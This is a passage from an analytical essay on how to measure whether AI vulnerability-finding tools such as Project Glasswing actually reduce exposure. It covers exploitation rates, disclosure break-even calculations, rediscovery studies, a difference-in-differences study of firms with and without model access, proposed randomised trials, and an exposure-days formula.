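The two rates are not quite comparable. The 1.4 per cent is the number of flaws added to the exploited list in six months divided by the number of CVEs published in those months, and 30 per cent of the added flaws were more than a year old. Without them, the overall rate is about 1.0 per cent, which is the better comparison if most of the AI-found flaws are recent. However, 14 cases are too few to show whether AI-found flaws are more or less dangerous than the rest, since their underlying rate could easily be anywhere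 from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent.

The low rate has two possible explanations, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the value of the fixes.

Most fixes installed before an attack may prevent little, because attackers would never have used the flaws. Installation data partly support this. Many machines stay vulnerable for weeks after a flaw is published, so attackers had plenty of targets, yet they left about 99 in 100 of the flaws unused.

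The other explanation for the low rate of exploitation is that defenders closed the flaws in time. Fixes that work prevent attacks, so a successful programme would also have a low rate. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) leans towards this explanation, noting that software makers found many of the flaws in their own products. The flaws don't look harmless either. According to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), half of those found by AI allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

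Both explanations are probably true of different software. A browser that updates itself may well have the fix on most machines before an attacker finishes an exploit. Server software that people update by hand gets fixes slowly, so it is more likely that attackers were not interested or have not attacked yet than that the fix stopped them. The Ghost flaw is one of the 14.

The count will also grow. About 61 per cent of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's 2026 list showed no evidence of attack in their first month. The big AI search programmes had hardly begun (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, 2026). Glasswing started in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes followed in May.

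### When disclosure pays

Publishing a flaw together with its fix replaces a small, long-lasting risk with a larger one that lasts until people install the fix. A simple calculation with invented inputs shows when this is worthwhile.

Suppose that a flaw would otherwise stay hidden for D = 1,000 days, and that on each of those days a vulnerable machine has a 0.01 per cent chance (h) of being attacked by someone who found the flaw independently. Adding up the days gives

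hidden risk = h × D = 0.01% × 1,000 = 10%

Once the flaw is public, the daily risk to an unpatched machine rises tenfold to 0.1 per cent (p), but it ends when the owner installs the fix. Under exponential uptake with half-life T, the average machine stays vulnerable for T / ln 2 days, which is the area under the survival curve. With a half-life of 45 days, as for the Windows programs, that is 64.9 days:

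public risk = p × T / ln 2 = 0.1% × 64.9 = 6.5%

Disclosure therefore lowers the risk from 10 to 6.5 per cent. Setting the two risks equal gives the break-even half-life:

T = ln 2 × D × h / p = 0.693 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 69 days

Disclosure does more good than harm if half the machines have the fix within 69 days. This estimate adds up the daily risks, which slightly overstates the total because an attacker can break into a machine for the first time only once. The exact figures are 9.5 and 6.1 per cent, with a break-even of 73 days.

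| Change to the inputs | Break-even half-life |
|---|---|
| None | 69 days |
| Attackers are five times as active after disclosure | 14 days |
| The risk while hidden doubles | 139 days |
| Both daily risks rise fivefold | 69 days |
| The flaw would stay hidden for only 200 days | 14 days |

AI can raise both daily risks because it helps attackers find hidden flaws and read patches. Only the ratio between the risks affects the break-even point, so faster exploits are not by themselves a reason for secrecy. But they raise the total risk on both sides, which makes quick installation more valuable.

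#### Where the calculation fails

The most doubtful assumption is that a hidden flaw disappears after 1,000 days. It might, if a developer rewrites the code. But if someone else finds and publishes it on day 1,000, everyone still faces the same race to install a fix. The total for waiting is then 10 per cent plus the later 6.5, and early disclosure is better at any half-life.

The risk from a hidden flaw is also likely to grow as AI tools that help develop exploits spread. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

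After disclosure, attacks tend to come in waves. A study by Bilge and Dumitraş, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found that the volume of attacks on 18 zero-days rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. If a single mass attack comes ten days after the fix is released, the share of machines still vulnerable that day matters far more than average exposure. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 45 days, that share is 86 per cent.

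In practice, some machines also get the fix very late or never. Suppose 10 per cent never get it and the others follow the 45-day curve. Over 1,000 days, the average risk after disclosure is 11.8 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the flaw stays hidden, even though the half-life for the other machines has not changed. For network appliances, with Cyentia's half-life of 369 days, the risk is about 35 per cent.

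Treating every published flaw as one that attackers will use causes an error in the opposite direction. If attackers ignore most published flaws, the average risk after disclosure is much lower than 0.1 per cent a day, and the break-even half-life is longer.

### Lohn and Jackson's race

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled what happens after disclosure using three curves fitted to data. The share of flaws with a patch follows a Weibull curve, and the share of machines that have installed an available patch follows an exponential one with a half-life of about 100 days. That is more than double the 45 days of Nappa and colleagues, whom they cite, possibly because the 45-day figure leaves out updates that never reached half the machines. The share of flaws with an exploit after t days is

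0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

which gives about 52 per cent after 55 days and 79 per cent after a year. Multiplying this by the share of machines still unpatched gives the share that an attacker could exploit. It peaks at 41 per cent on day 55 and is 8.5 per cent after a year.

The model makes it possible to compare different uses of AI. The last two rows below come from rerunning the published curves.

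| Scenario | Peak share exploitable | Day of peak | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41% | 55 | 8.5% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 36% | 45 | 6% |
| Administrators install five times faster | 28% | about 18 | under 1% |

If attackers can build every exploit immediately, which is closer to the situation in late 2026, a machine is exploitable for as long as it is unpatched, about 173 days on average. Writing patches instantly would cut that to 144 days, while installing them five times faster instead would cut it to 58.

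The comparison probably makes patch writing look more useful than it is, because the model covers only the 22 per cent of flaws that had no patch when they became public. The other 78 per cent had no writing delay left. On the other hand, Lohn and Jackson assume that the three delays are independent. An exploit can also exist without being used, so the 41 per cent figure counts machines that are open to attack, not necessarily broken into. The model starts at disclosure, so it cannot show whether to disclose at all, but its results, like the break-even calculation, indicate that installation speed matters most.

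### Choosing what to install first

Administrators who cannot install every fix quickly have to guess which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. Security researchers judge a policy for choosing fixes by its coverage, which is the share of exploited flaws that it fixes, and its efficiency, which is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploit.

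Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will use 14 of them. These numbers are invented too.

| Policy | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 1,000 | 14 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Fix those rated high or critical | 500 | 10 | 71% | 2% |
| Fix those with an EPSS score of at least 10% | 50 | 8 | 57% | 16% |
| Fix those already under attack | 14 | 14 | 100% | 100% |

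The last policy looks perfect only because neither measure accounts for time. It doesn't protect the first people attacked, and it depends on a complete list of attacks. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were in the KEV catalogue.

In the data behind *Certifying Ghosts*, EPSS gave scores below 10 per cent to 42 per cent of the flaws that attackers used within a day. Flaws with higher scores were also exploited slightly later than those with lower scores. This is partly expected, because EPSS estimates whether an attack will happen rather than how soon, and there is little evidence about a flaw on its first day. The weakness still matters for flaws found by AI, most of which reach administrators with no history of attacks.

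CISA (2026) made a similar trade-off in Directive 26-04, issued in June, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. According to VulnCheck, the deadline can be as short as three days, depending on factors such as evidence of exploitation and exposure to the internet.

Installing only the fixes with high EPSS scores can protect more machines before an attack if it lets a company install them faster. A company that installs all 1,000 fixes slowly, and has each one on only 14 per cent of its machines when the exploit appears, protects an average of 14 per cent of its machines in time across the 14 exploited flaws. If it installs only the 50 fixes with high EPSS scores, which cover 57 per cent of the exploited flaws, and gets them onto half of its machines by then, the average is about 29 per cent (57% × 50%).

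## Separating the AI's effect from what would have happened anyway

A fix that reaches a machine before an attacker does counts as a benefit of an AI tool only if it would have come later, or never, without the tool. Measuring the tool's effect therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Researchers call the latter the counterfactual, and it cannot be observed.

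### Flaws someone else would have found

Suppose an AI model finds the faulty multiplication in libmoth, the invented image library, and the maintainer fixes it. If a volunteer would otherwise have reported the flaw a month later, the model saved users a month of exposure. If a criminal would have found it before the volunteer did, the model prevented break-ins. If the developers would have rewritten that code before anybody noticed the flaw, the fix achieved little and gave attackers a hint about how to attack machines that had not installed it. Counting fixes gives the model the same credit in all three cases.

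Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, make this argument about the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They say a report's value depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before someone friendly did. If each event happens at a constant yearly rate, that probability is

a / (a + b + o)

where a is the rate at which attackers would find the flaw, b the rate at which friendly searchers would, and o the rate at which the faulty code goes out of use. With invented rates of 1, 4 and 10 per cent a year, attackers win the race once in 15 times, or about 7 per cent. If AI makes attackers and friendly searchers both five times as fast, attackers win 5 times in 35, or 14 per cent, and each report is worth twice as much. If only friendly searchers speed up, attackers win once in 31 times, and one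 more friendly tool adds less than it did before.

Fixing flaws reported by AI can also displace fixes for flaws reported by people. In the queue example, libmoth's team could fix ten flaws a month, and AI raised its valid reports from six a month to 30. If the team picks ten of the 30 roughly at random, it fixes on average eight AI-reported flaws and two reported by people. An AI company's dashboard would show eight fixes a month, but the team would be fixing only four more than before. This may still be worthwhile if the AI finds worse flaws, but judging that requires counting fixes from every source.

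### How often two people find the same flaw

If someone else would soon have found the same flaw, the first finder gets credit only for speed. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the US research organisation RAND of a private group's 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The estimate assumes that the owner of such a collection removes publicly known flaws at regular intervals. In the median year, other people had found and published 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the collection. The median was 0.87 per cent over 90 days, and the share was about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else published the flaw.

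Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from public records. Of the 2,679 flaws they looked at, mostly of high or critical severity, 12.7 per cent had a second, independent reporter. The rate was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android.

Their original figures were higher still. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15 to 20 per cent within a year, against RAND's 6. Shortly afterwards, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records were either automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports from one person. The revised paper removed them, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

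The remaining gap between the RAND and Harvard results probably exists because the teams studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's flaws came from skilled researchers who kept them secret and may have used methods that few others did. Harvard's flaws had all been reported, mostly in very popular software. Both methods miss people who find a flaw and tell nobody, including most attackers. The Harvard count also effectively stops when a patch comes out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. Records are also poor. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in OpenSSL for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

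Atefi and colleagues later studied a much larger set of Chrome and Firefox reports. In Chrome, people rediscovered 8.6 per cent of the flaws in the public version and 4.3 per cent of those in the test versions. But developers fixed the test-version flaws in 12 days on average, against 81 for the public version, so others had much less time to rediscover them. In Firefox, people rediscovered 9.3 per cent of the public-version flaws and 12.4 per cent of the test-version flaws.

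All of these rates predate the AI systems that now search the same code. If RAND's rate of 5.76 per cent a year is right for people, and AI makes rediscovery five times as fast, which is a guess, about 26 per cent of flaws would have a second finder within a year (1 − 0.9424⁵). *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) has some direct evidence from May 2026, when three other models each had three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, in none.

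GPT-5.5 found three of the six bugs at least once, for about $61 in total. The tasks seem to have directed the models to particular files, which is much easier than searching a whole project. Even so, companies cannot assume that a flaw found by their best model would otherwise have stayed hidden for seven years.

### Comparing firms with and without access

Rediscovery rates give only a rough idea of what would have happened without the AI. Comparing organisations that had an AI tool with similar ones that did not is more direct. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, makes this comparison for Project Glasswing using public vulnerability records.

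The group with access to Mythos Preview consists of 13 organisations: Glasswing's 12 launch partners (including Microsoft, Google and Apple) and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The comparison group has 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from using any of its models, so none of these firms could get access later. They had Chinese models, which performed considerably worse in independent tests, so the study measures the benefit of Mythos Preview over weaker AI tools rather than over no AI at all.

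Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 published flaws a month to 80, while a firm without it goes from 10 to 12. The first grew by a factor of 2.67 and the second by 1.2. Dividing one by the other gives 2.2, so access raised disclosures by about 120 per cent. The method assumes that without access, both firms would have grown by the same factor. The regression does this for all 280 firms at once:

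log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of a firm's flaws published in a given month. The firm effect controls for lasting differences in size, the month effect controls for anything that affected all firms in the same month, and β measures the effect of access. Mosk estimated β at 0.784 for October 2025 to September 2026. Since e^0.784 is 2.19, published flaws rose by about 120 per cent, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month.

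| Version of the comparison | Estimated rise | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 267 Chinese firms | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| Model of raw counts, which gives large firms more weight | 211% | 75% to 454% |
| Own growth trend for the Glasswing firms | 99% | 32% to 199% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 only | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
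| Placebo: access dated a year too early | −3% | −21% to 18% |

The percentages are converted from Mosk's coefficients and standard errors. With only 13 firms in the group with access, ordinary standard errors can be too small. Tests designed for that situation widen the main range only slightly, to about 40 to 240 per cent.

In the placebo test, Mosk pretended that access began a year earlier and found no effect, so the two groups were not already drifting apart at that time. The estimate also holds when any one Glasswing firm is left out. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison changes nothing because they had only ten flaws between them.

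The 40 per cent figure looks much weaker, but it covers only the first two months after the launch, when the main comparison also showed smaller effects than in later months. Mosk stopped there because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June without naming them. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch. If some of the 26 firms were among them, the comparison understates the effect.

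The row for Claude Opus 4.6 deserves more attention than Mosk gives it. Anthropic released that model publicly in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use it either. Allowing for its release cuts the estimated effect of Mythos Preview roughly in half. Some of that reduction may still be due to Mythos Preview, because partners were already using it in March. But the headline estimate of 120 per cent probably includes some effect of ordinary access to Anthropic's models.

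#### Who found the extra flaws

Mosk checked whether the firms were merely publishing old flaws they had saved up. They apparently were not, since the median time between reserving a CVE ID and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

Credited finds by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32, which accounts for about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if flaws with no finder named in the vendor's own advisory count as internal. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54, and most of that growth came from people who had no credit in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so the model cannot have made most of those finds directly, though public AI tools may explain many of them. Because the 120 per cent rise includes outsiders' reports, the internal finds are better evidence of the model's own effect.

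Chinese disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Chinese vendors must report flaws to the government within two days, and a tighter policy after April would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of such a change. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46, and more independent researchers got credit for flaws in Chinese products. Flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret would not appear in any public record.

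### Whether fixing slowed down

If AI doubled the number of flaws that the same people had to fix, fixes should have slowed. Mosk tested this on two sets of flaws. The first was 658 flaws from 116 vendors, reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that passes researchers' findings to vendors. The programme records the date of each report and the date it publishes an advisory, after the vendor has shipped a fix. The second test measured how soon four makers of Linux distributions (Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE) shipped fixes for 14,855 published flaws that they tracked. Both tests used other non-Chinese software for comparison.

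| Outcome | Glasswing flaws before access | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from Zero Day Initiative report to fix | typically about 109 | 28% shorter | 54% shorter to 13% longer |
| Fixed within 90 days of that report | 28.1% | +13.4 points | −28.4 to +55.2 points |
| Fixed by Linux distributions within 30 days of publication | 78.9% | −3.1 points | −21.1 to +14.8 points |
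| Fixed by Linux distributions within 90 days | 83.4% | −4.5 points | −11.4 to +2.4 points |
| Days to a distribution's fix, if it shipped one | median of 1 | 40% longer | 25% shorter to 163% longer |

Neither test detected a slowdown. Mosk concludes that the data rule out vendors becoming more than about 13 per cent slower, and the share of flaws that distributions fix within 90 days falling by more than about 11 percentage points.

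The second limit still allows for a large slowdown. Distributions had left 16.6 per cent of Glasswing flaws unfixed after 90 days, and an 11.4-point fall in the share fixed would raise that to 28 per cent, an increase of more than two thirds. All three estimates for distributions suggest slower fixing, though none is distinguishable from zero. The range for fixes within 90 days of a Zero Day Initiative report is so wide that it is consistent with almost any conclusion.

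The Zero Day Initiative data have the same weakness as a mean time to remediate, because they include a flaw only after the vendor has fixed it. If access to the AI led the Glasswing firms to leave more of these reports open, the firms could appear to fix flaws faster because the open reports would be missing from the data. The reports are also few and come from outside researchers, so a vendor could handle them promptly while a long internal list of AI findings went unfixed.

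Such a list seems to exist, since Anthropic says most of the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first month were still unpublished. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 organisations. He acknowledges that limited capacity to fix flaws may be holding up the disclosure of the rest.

The study's most important limitation is that it covers disclosures and vendors' fixes but has no data on whether or when anyone installed the fixes. Doubling disclosures could close twice as many holes on machines that update automatically, but it could also leave an administrator of 500 servers with a longer list of patches to install.

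### Attackers and outside researchers

After the launch, attackers used a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' flaws, but about the same number. The share attacked within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4 per cent. Both before and after the launch, attackers used about 6.5 of each month's newly published flaws within three months.

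The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall simply because more flaws are published. If attackers use 14 of 1,000 flaws, and the firms publish another 1,200 that attackers ignore, the share drops from 1.4 to 0.6 per cent without preventing a single attack. Mosk himself treats the fall as evidence that attackers weren't using the extra flaws, and says it doesn't show that the firms got to any flaw before an attacker would have. If they did, the effect should show up later, because before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months.

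The counts are also small. Mosk says they rule out a doubling of attacks, and his standard errors support that for attacks within two or three months of publication. The three-month range runs from 68 per cent fewer attacks to 38 per cent more. The one-month range runs from 54 per cent fewer to 164 per cent more, so a doubling within one month remains possible.

Access also changed where other people searched. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had credits for finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They did not become less active overall. The shift was small in absolute terms, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for a typical specialist, and some of the decline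 may be part of a drift that began in 2025.

If researchers who used to search Microsoft's code now search a smaller company's, some of the benefit of Mythos Preview goes to companies that never had it, and comparing companies with and without access misses that benefit. A few researchers also moved to Chinese products, which would raise the comparison group's count and make the effect of access look slightly smaller.

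### Reconciling the study with the open-source record

Mosk found no slowdown, yet maintainers had patched only 12.4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Both findings can be correct, partly because most of the 13 organisations fix their own products, whereas many of Anthropic's open-source reports go to volunteers.

The measurements also differ in which flaws they count. Suppose a vendor used to receive 100 reports a month and fixed 50 of them, taking 20 days each. Now it receives 1,000 and fixes 100, still taking 20 days each. In a study that counts only flaws that have been fixed and published, disclosures would double and the time to fix a flaw would stay the same. On a dashboard that counts every report, the fixed share would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, because the dashboard includes the 900 unfixed flaws.

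Mosk's own data contain weak evidence that open source benefited less. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, is one of the 13 organisations. Its published flaws averaged 8.9 a month before the launch, 13.0 in April and May, and 9.5 from June to September. Microsoft's went from about 100 to 592 over the same period. This is only one organisation, and most open-source projects are outside it, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if maintainers were already at full capacity.

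### What randomised trials of warnings have found

Mosk had to work with the firms that Anthropic chose. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Nobody seems to have run such a trial of an AI security tool and tracked fixes through to installation. But researchers have run randomised trials of a simpler intervention, telling people that their systems are vulnerable.

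The clearest example is an experiment that followed the 2014 disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. Just over two weeks after the disclosure, a scan found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The researchers excluded devices that owners probably couldn't patch and two large networks that didn't manage their own machines. They randomly split the remaining 4,648 contact addresses in two, emailed one half on 28 April and the other on 7 May, and rescanned the machines every eight hours.

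| Time after the first emails | Operators already notified | Operators not yet notified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20.6% | 10.8% | 9.8 points |
| Eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |

By the eighth day, the email had raised the share of operators that had begun to patch by 47 per cent, with the true difference estimated at between about 10 and 15 percentage points. The second half caught up after getting its email, and both groups levelled off at around 57 per cent. The trial therefore shows that a warning leads operators to patch sooner, but it does not establish whether it leads more of them to patch eventually. A gap of about 11 percentage points over the first eight days amounts to a little under one day less exposure per operator.

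That is probably generous, because an operator with 200 vulnerable servers counted as patching once it had fixed one. Many recipients also learned nothing new from the emails. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, and the most common reason they gave for having machines that were still vulnerable was that someone else controlled them.

The unnotified group is most useful for interpreting other results. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) summarises several notification campaigns. In one, on websites with WordPress flaws, no more than 26.5 per cent of the sites were fixed. In another, on a misconfiguration of internet name servers, 54 per cent of the servers and 98 per cent of the affected domains were fixed after an indirect approach. Without a control group, we can't tell how many of these fixes the campaigns caused. More than a quarter of the unwarned Heartbleed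 operators began to patch within eight days, so a campaign after which 26.5 per cent of sites were fixed might have achieved nothing.

Later trials varied the message. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) describes an experiment that assigned website owners to receive a letter, an email or no message. Some messages also described a possible attack. The researchers balanced the groups by type of flaw, monitored the sites for a month, and then emailed everyone who was still vulnerable, including the control group. Letters worked better than emails.

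Earlier warnings about security flaws had helped many operators but left the vast majority of systems unpatched, so Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran an experiment on more than 24,000 domains, reported in *Didn't You Hear Me?*. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) calls the results of notification studies inconclusive in many areas and notes that the field had no established method.

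### A trial for an AI tool

An AI tool could go through the same kind of test. The difficulty is that researchers would have to withhold known flaws from the maintainers in the control group. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), a study of online advertising firms, notified its control group at the end and argued that the delay did minimal harm. That argument would be hard to make for a flaw that lets strangers take over a hospital's servers.

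Anthropic could avoid this problem by running a trial on its backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws, because many projects are already waiting for reports. If it sent the reports in random order, the average wait would be no longer than it is now. Critical flaws would stay outside the trial and go to maintainers at once, as would any flaw that attackers began to exploit.

Suppose Anthropic has validated flaws in several hundred willing projects. The trial would assign each project to one of three groups:

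- Maintainers get the reports after 90 days.
- Maintainers get the reports immediately.
- Maintainers get the reports immediately, each with a patch that someone has tested against several exploits.

Researchers have to randomize whole projects rather than single flaws, because reports to the same project compete for its maintainer's time. Projects that share maintainers or depend on each other's code should go into the same group. The advertising researchers worried that a notified firm would alert its business partners, and libmoth's maintainer might similarly warn thumbkit's maintainer.

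The 90-day period would start for every project on the day of assignment. At the end, testers who don't know a project's group would check which flaws have a working fix in a released version. The group still waiting would show what happens without the AI, since any fixes there would come from someone else's discovery or from ordinary changes to the code. To detect whether the AI's findings displace other security work, the trial would count all the security fixes each project made, including those for flaws that people reported, and measure how long those took.

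A second stage could measure whether the fixes are installed. The researchers would study server software that internet scans can identify. When a fix came out, they would send a notice to a randomly chosen half of the operators, as in the Heartbleed trial. They would then compare the share of machines with the fix between the two groups after 30 and 90 days. An operator with many servers would count as one unit, and the scans would have to recognise backported fixes.

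The size of such a trial depends on the question. If each project has 7.5 flaws, about the average in Anthropic's record, and flaws in the same project behave alike to a moderate degree (a correlation of 0.2), the trial needs 1 + 6.5 × 0.2 = 2.3 times as many flaws as it would if they were independent. Under these assumptions, the following sample sizes give the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

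| Question | Assumed result after 90 days | Projects per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does an immediate report lead to more fixes than waiting? | 12% fixed against 1% | 23 |
| Does a tested patch help more than a report alone? | 20% fixed against 12% | 100 |

The 1 per cent is close to RAND's 90-day rediscovery rate, and the 12 per cent is close to the share of Anthropic's reports with a patch. Both trials would fit within the 680 projects Anthropic has already contacted.

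Attacks are much harder to study this way. If attackers use 1 per cent of flaws and the tool cuts that to 0.5 per cent, then by the same calculation a trial would need about 10,700 flaws in each group, roughly twice as many as Anthropic had reported to all projects by November. A trial of realistic size would have to measure how many machines get the fix and how soon instead.

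## A measure of defensive AI based on installed fixes

A measure of defensive AI has to reflect how early people installed a fix and whether the fix would have come without the AI. One formula can account for both by comparing what happened to each flaw with an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had used the AI.

### The formula

For each flaw the tool reported, take the share of installations exposed without the AI, subtract the share exposed with it, and add up the difference day by day. Multiply by the number of installations and a risk weight, then sum over all the flaws:

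V = Σ w × N × ∫ [S₀(t) − S₁(t)] dt, with t running from 0 to H

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The exposure that the tool removed |
| Σ | The sum over every flaw the tool reported |
| N | The number of installations that contain the flaw |
| t | Days since the tool reported the flaw |
| S₀(t) | The share of installations that would be exposed on day t without the tool |
| S₁(t) | The share exposed on day t with the tool in use |
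| H | The day on which counting stops |
| w | The risk weight, here the chance that an attacker breaks into one exposed installation on one day |

An installation is exposed if it contains the flaw and has no working fix. V is the number of exposure-days avoided if w is 1 for every flaw, and roughly the number of break-ins avoided if w is a daily chance of attack. Researchers can estimate S₀ from a trial, rediscovery rates, or a comparison group like the one in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*.

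Suppose 10,000 machines run libmoth, the invented image library, and a fix comes out the day the AI reports a flaw. Without the AI, a volunteer would have found the flaw and the fix would have come out 200 days later. In both cases, once the fix is out, half of the machines still without it install it every 45 days. Over a year, the average machine is exposed for 64.7 days with the AI and 259.8 days without it. The difference is 195.1 days per machine, or about 1.95 million exposure-days across all 10,000 machines.

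#### The weight before and after publication

A single weight is wrong for this example because releasing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. With the AI, that happens on day 0. Without it, the flaw stays hidden until day 200. The weights therefore have to go inside the integral, with w₀ for the case without the AI and w₁ for the case with it:

V = Σ N × ∫ [w₀(t) S₀(t) − w₁(t) S₁(t)] dt

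The table uses the invented risks from the break-even calculation, 0.01 per cent a day while a flaw is hidden and 0.1 per cent a day for an unpatched machine once the flaw is public.

| What would have happened without the AI | Counted over | Risk per machine without the AI | Risk with the AI | Break-ins avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer's fix comes out on day 200 | One year | 7.98% | 6.47% | 151 |
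| Nobody finds the flaw | One year | 3.65% | 6.47% | −282 |
| Nobody finds the flaw | 1,000 days | 10.00% | 6.49% | 351 |

If every exposed day had the public weight of 0.1 per cent, the first row would show 1,951 break-ins avoided, about 13 times too many. The second row is negative because the count stops too soon. After a year, few machines still have the public flaw, while all of them would still have the hidden one. H should therefore be several years for flaws that nobody else was likely to find.

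Risk also varies between machines. In Directive 26-04, CISA (2026) tells US federal agencies to prioritize fixes by whether a system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much damage a successful attack can do. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, explains that an agency's deadline can move, because taking a system off the internet lowers its priority and a later KEV listing raises it. Fixes in the lowest tier have no fixed date and can wait for the next major upgrade. Sistany objects that exposure, automation and KEV status are mostly stand-ins for the chance that someone else finds the flaw, and that they are carried over from a time when finding flaws was expensive.

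Analysts should set the weights when a flaw becomes public, before they know whether attackers will use it. If they set them afterwards, the result would depend on one or two flaws. According to *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026), Project Glasswing had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack by August. By November, VulnCheck knew of two exploited flaws among those credited to Anthropic.

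The weights also matter because unfixed flaws may be worse than fixed ones. Sistany argues that teams make the easy fixes first and put off flaws in a system's basic design, which tend to be more useful to attackers. Suppose a product has 60 easily fixed flaws with a weight of 1 and 40 hard ones with a weight of 3. Fixing the easy ones closes 60 per cent of the flaws but removes only a third of the risk. Sistany concedes that there are exceptions, such as memory bugs in code that reads untrusted files. These bugs, which include the libmoth flaw, are usually easy to fix and useful to attackers.

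### Two invented tools

Suppose tool A finds 1,000 real flaws and tool B finds 100. Maintainers fix 6 per cent of A's flaws upstream and 70 per cent of B's. Each flaw affects 10,000 installations, and an exposure is one flaw on one installation.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fixed upstream | 60 | 70 |
| Installations updated by day 90 | 30% | 60% |
| Exposures closed by day 90 | 180,000 | 420,000 |
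| Exposures closed if half of B's fixes would have come anyway | 180,000 | 210,000 |

A finds ten times as many flaws, but B closes more than twice as many exposures. If half of B's fixes would have been installed without it, B leads by only 210,000 exposures to 180,000. If 57 per cent would have been, the two tools are level. Both comparisons assume that none of A's fixes would have been installed anyway, which favours A.

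A would also match B's 420,000 if maintainers fixed 14 per cent of its flaws instead of 6, if its flaws were 2.3 times as dangerous on average, or if each flaw affected 23,000 installations. These are large differences, but Anthropic's dashboard shows that a fix rate can double in a few months, so an early comparison could later reverse.

The counts in the table describe day 90 only. If installations get the fixes at a steady rate, A avoids about 8.6 million exposure-days over the 90 days and B about 21.7 million. Removing half of B's fixes from the count lowers its total to 10.9 million. If those fixes would instead have come 60 days later without B, B still avoids about 20.3 million, because most of their benefit within the 90 days came from being early. An estimate of S₀ must therefore include when each flaw would have been fixed without the AI, as well as whether it would have been.

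The tools also use different amounts of maintainers' time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) proposes counting accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. If reading a report takes one hour and writing a repair takes three, as assumed earlier, A uses 1,180 hours for 60 fixes, or nearly 20 hours each. B uses 310 hours for 70, or about four and a half hours each. If maintainers are already at full capacity, the extra hours for A are taken from other security work, and V reflects that loss only if someone also counts the fixes that A displaced.

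### Earlier proposals

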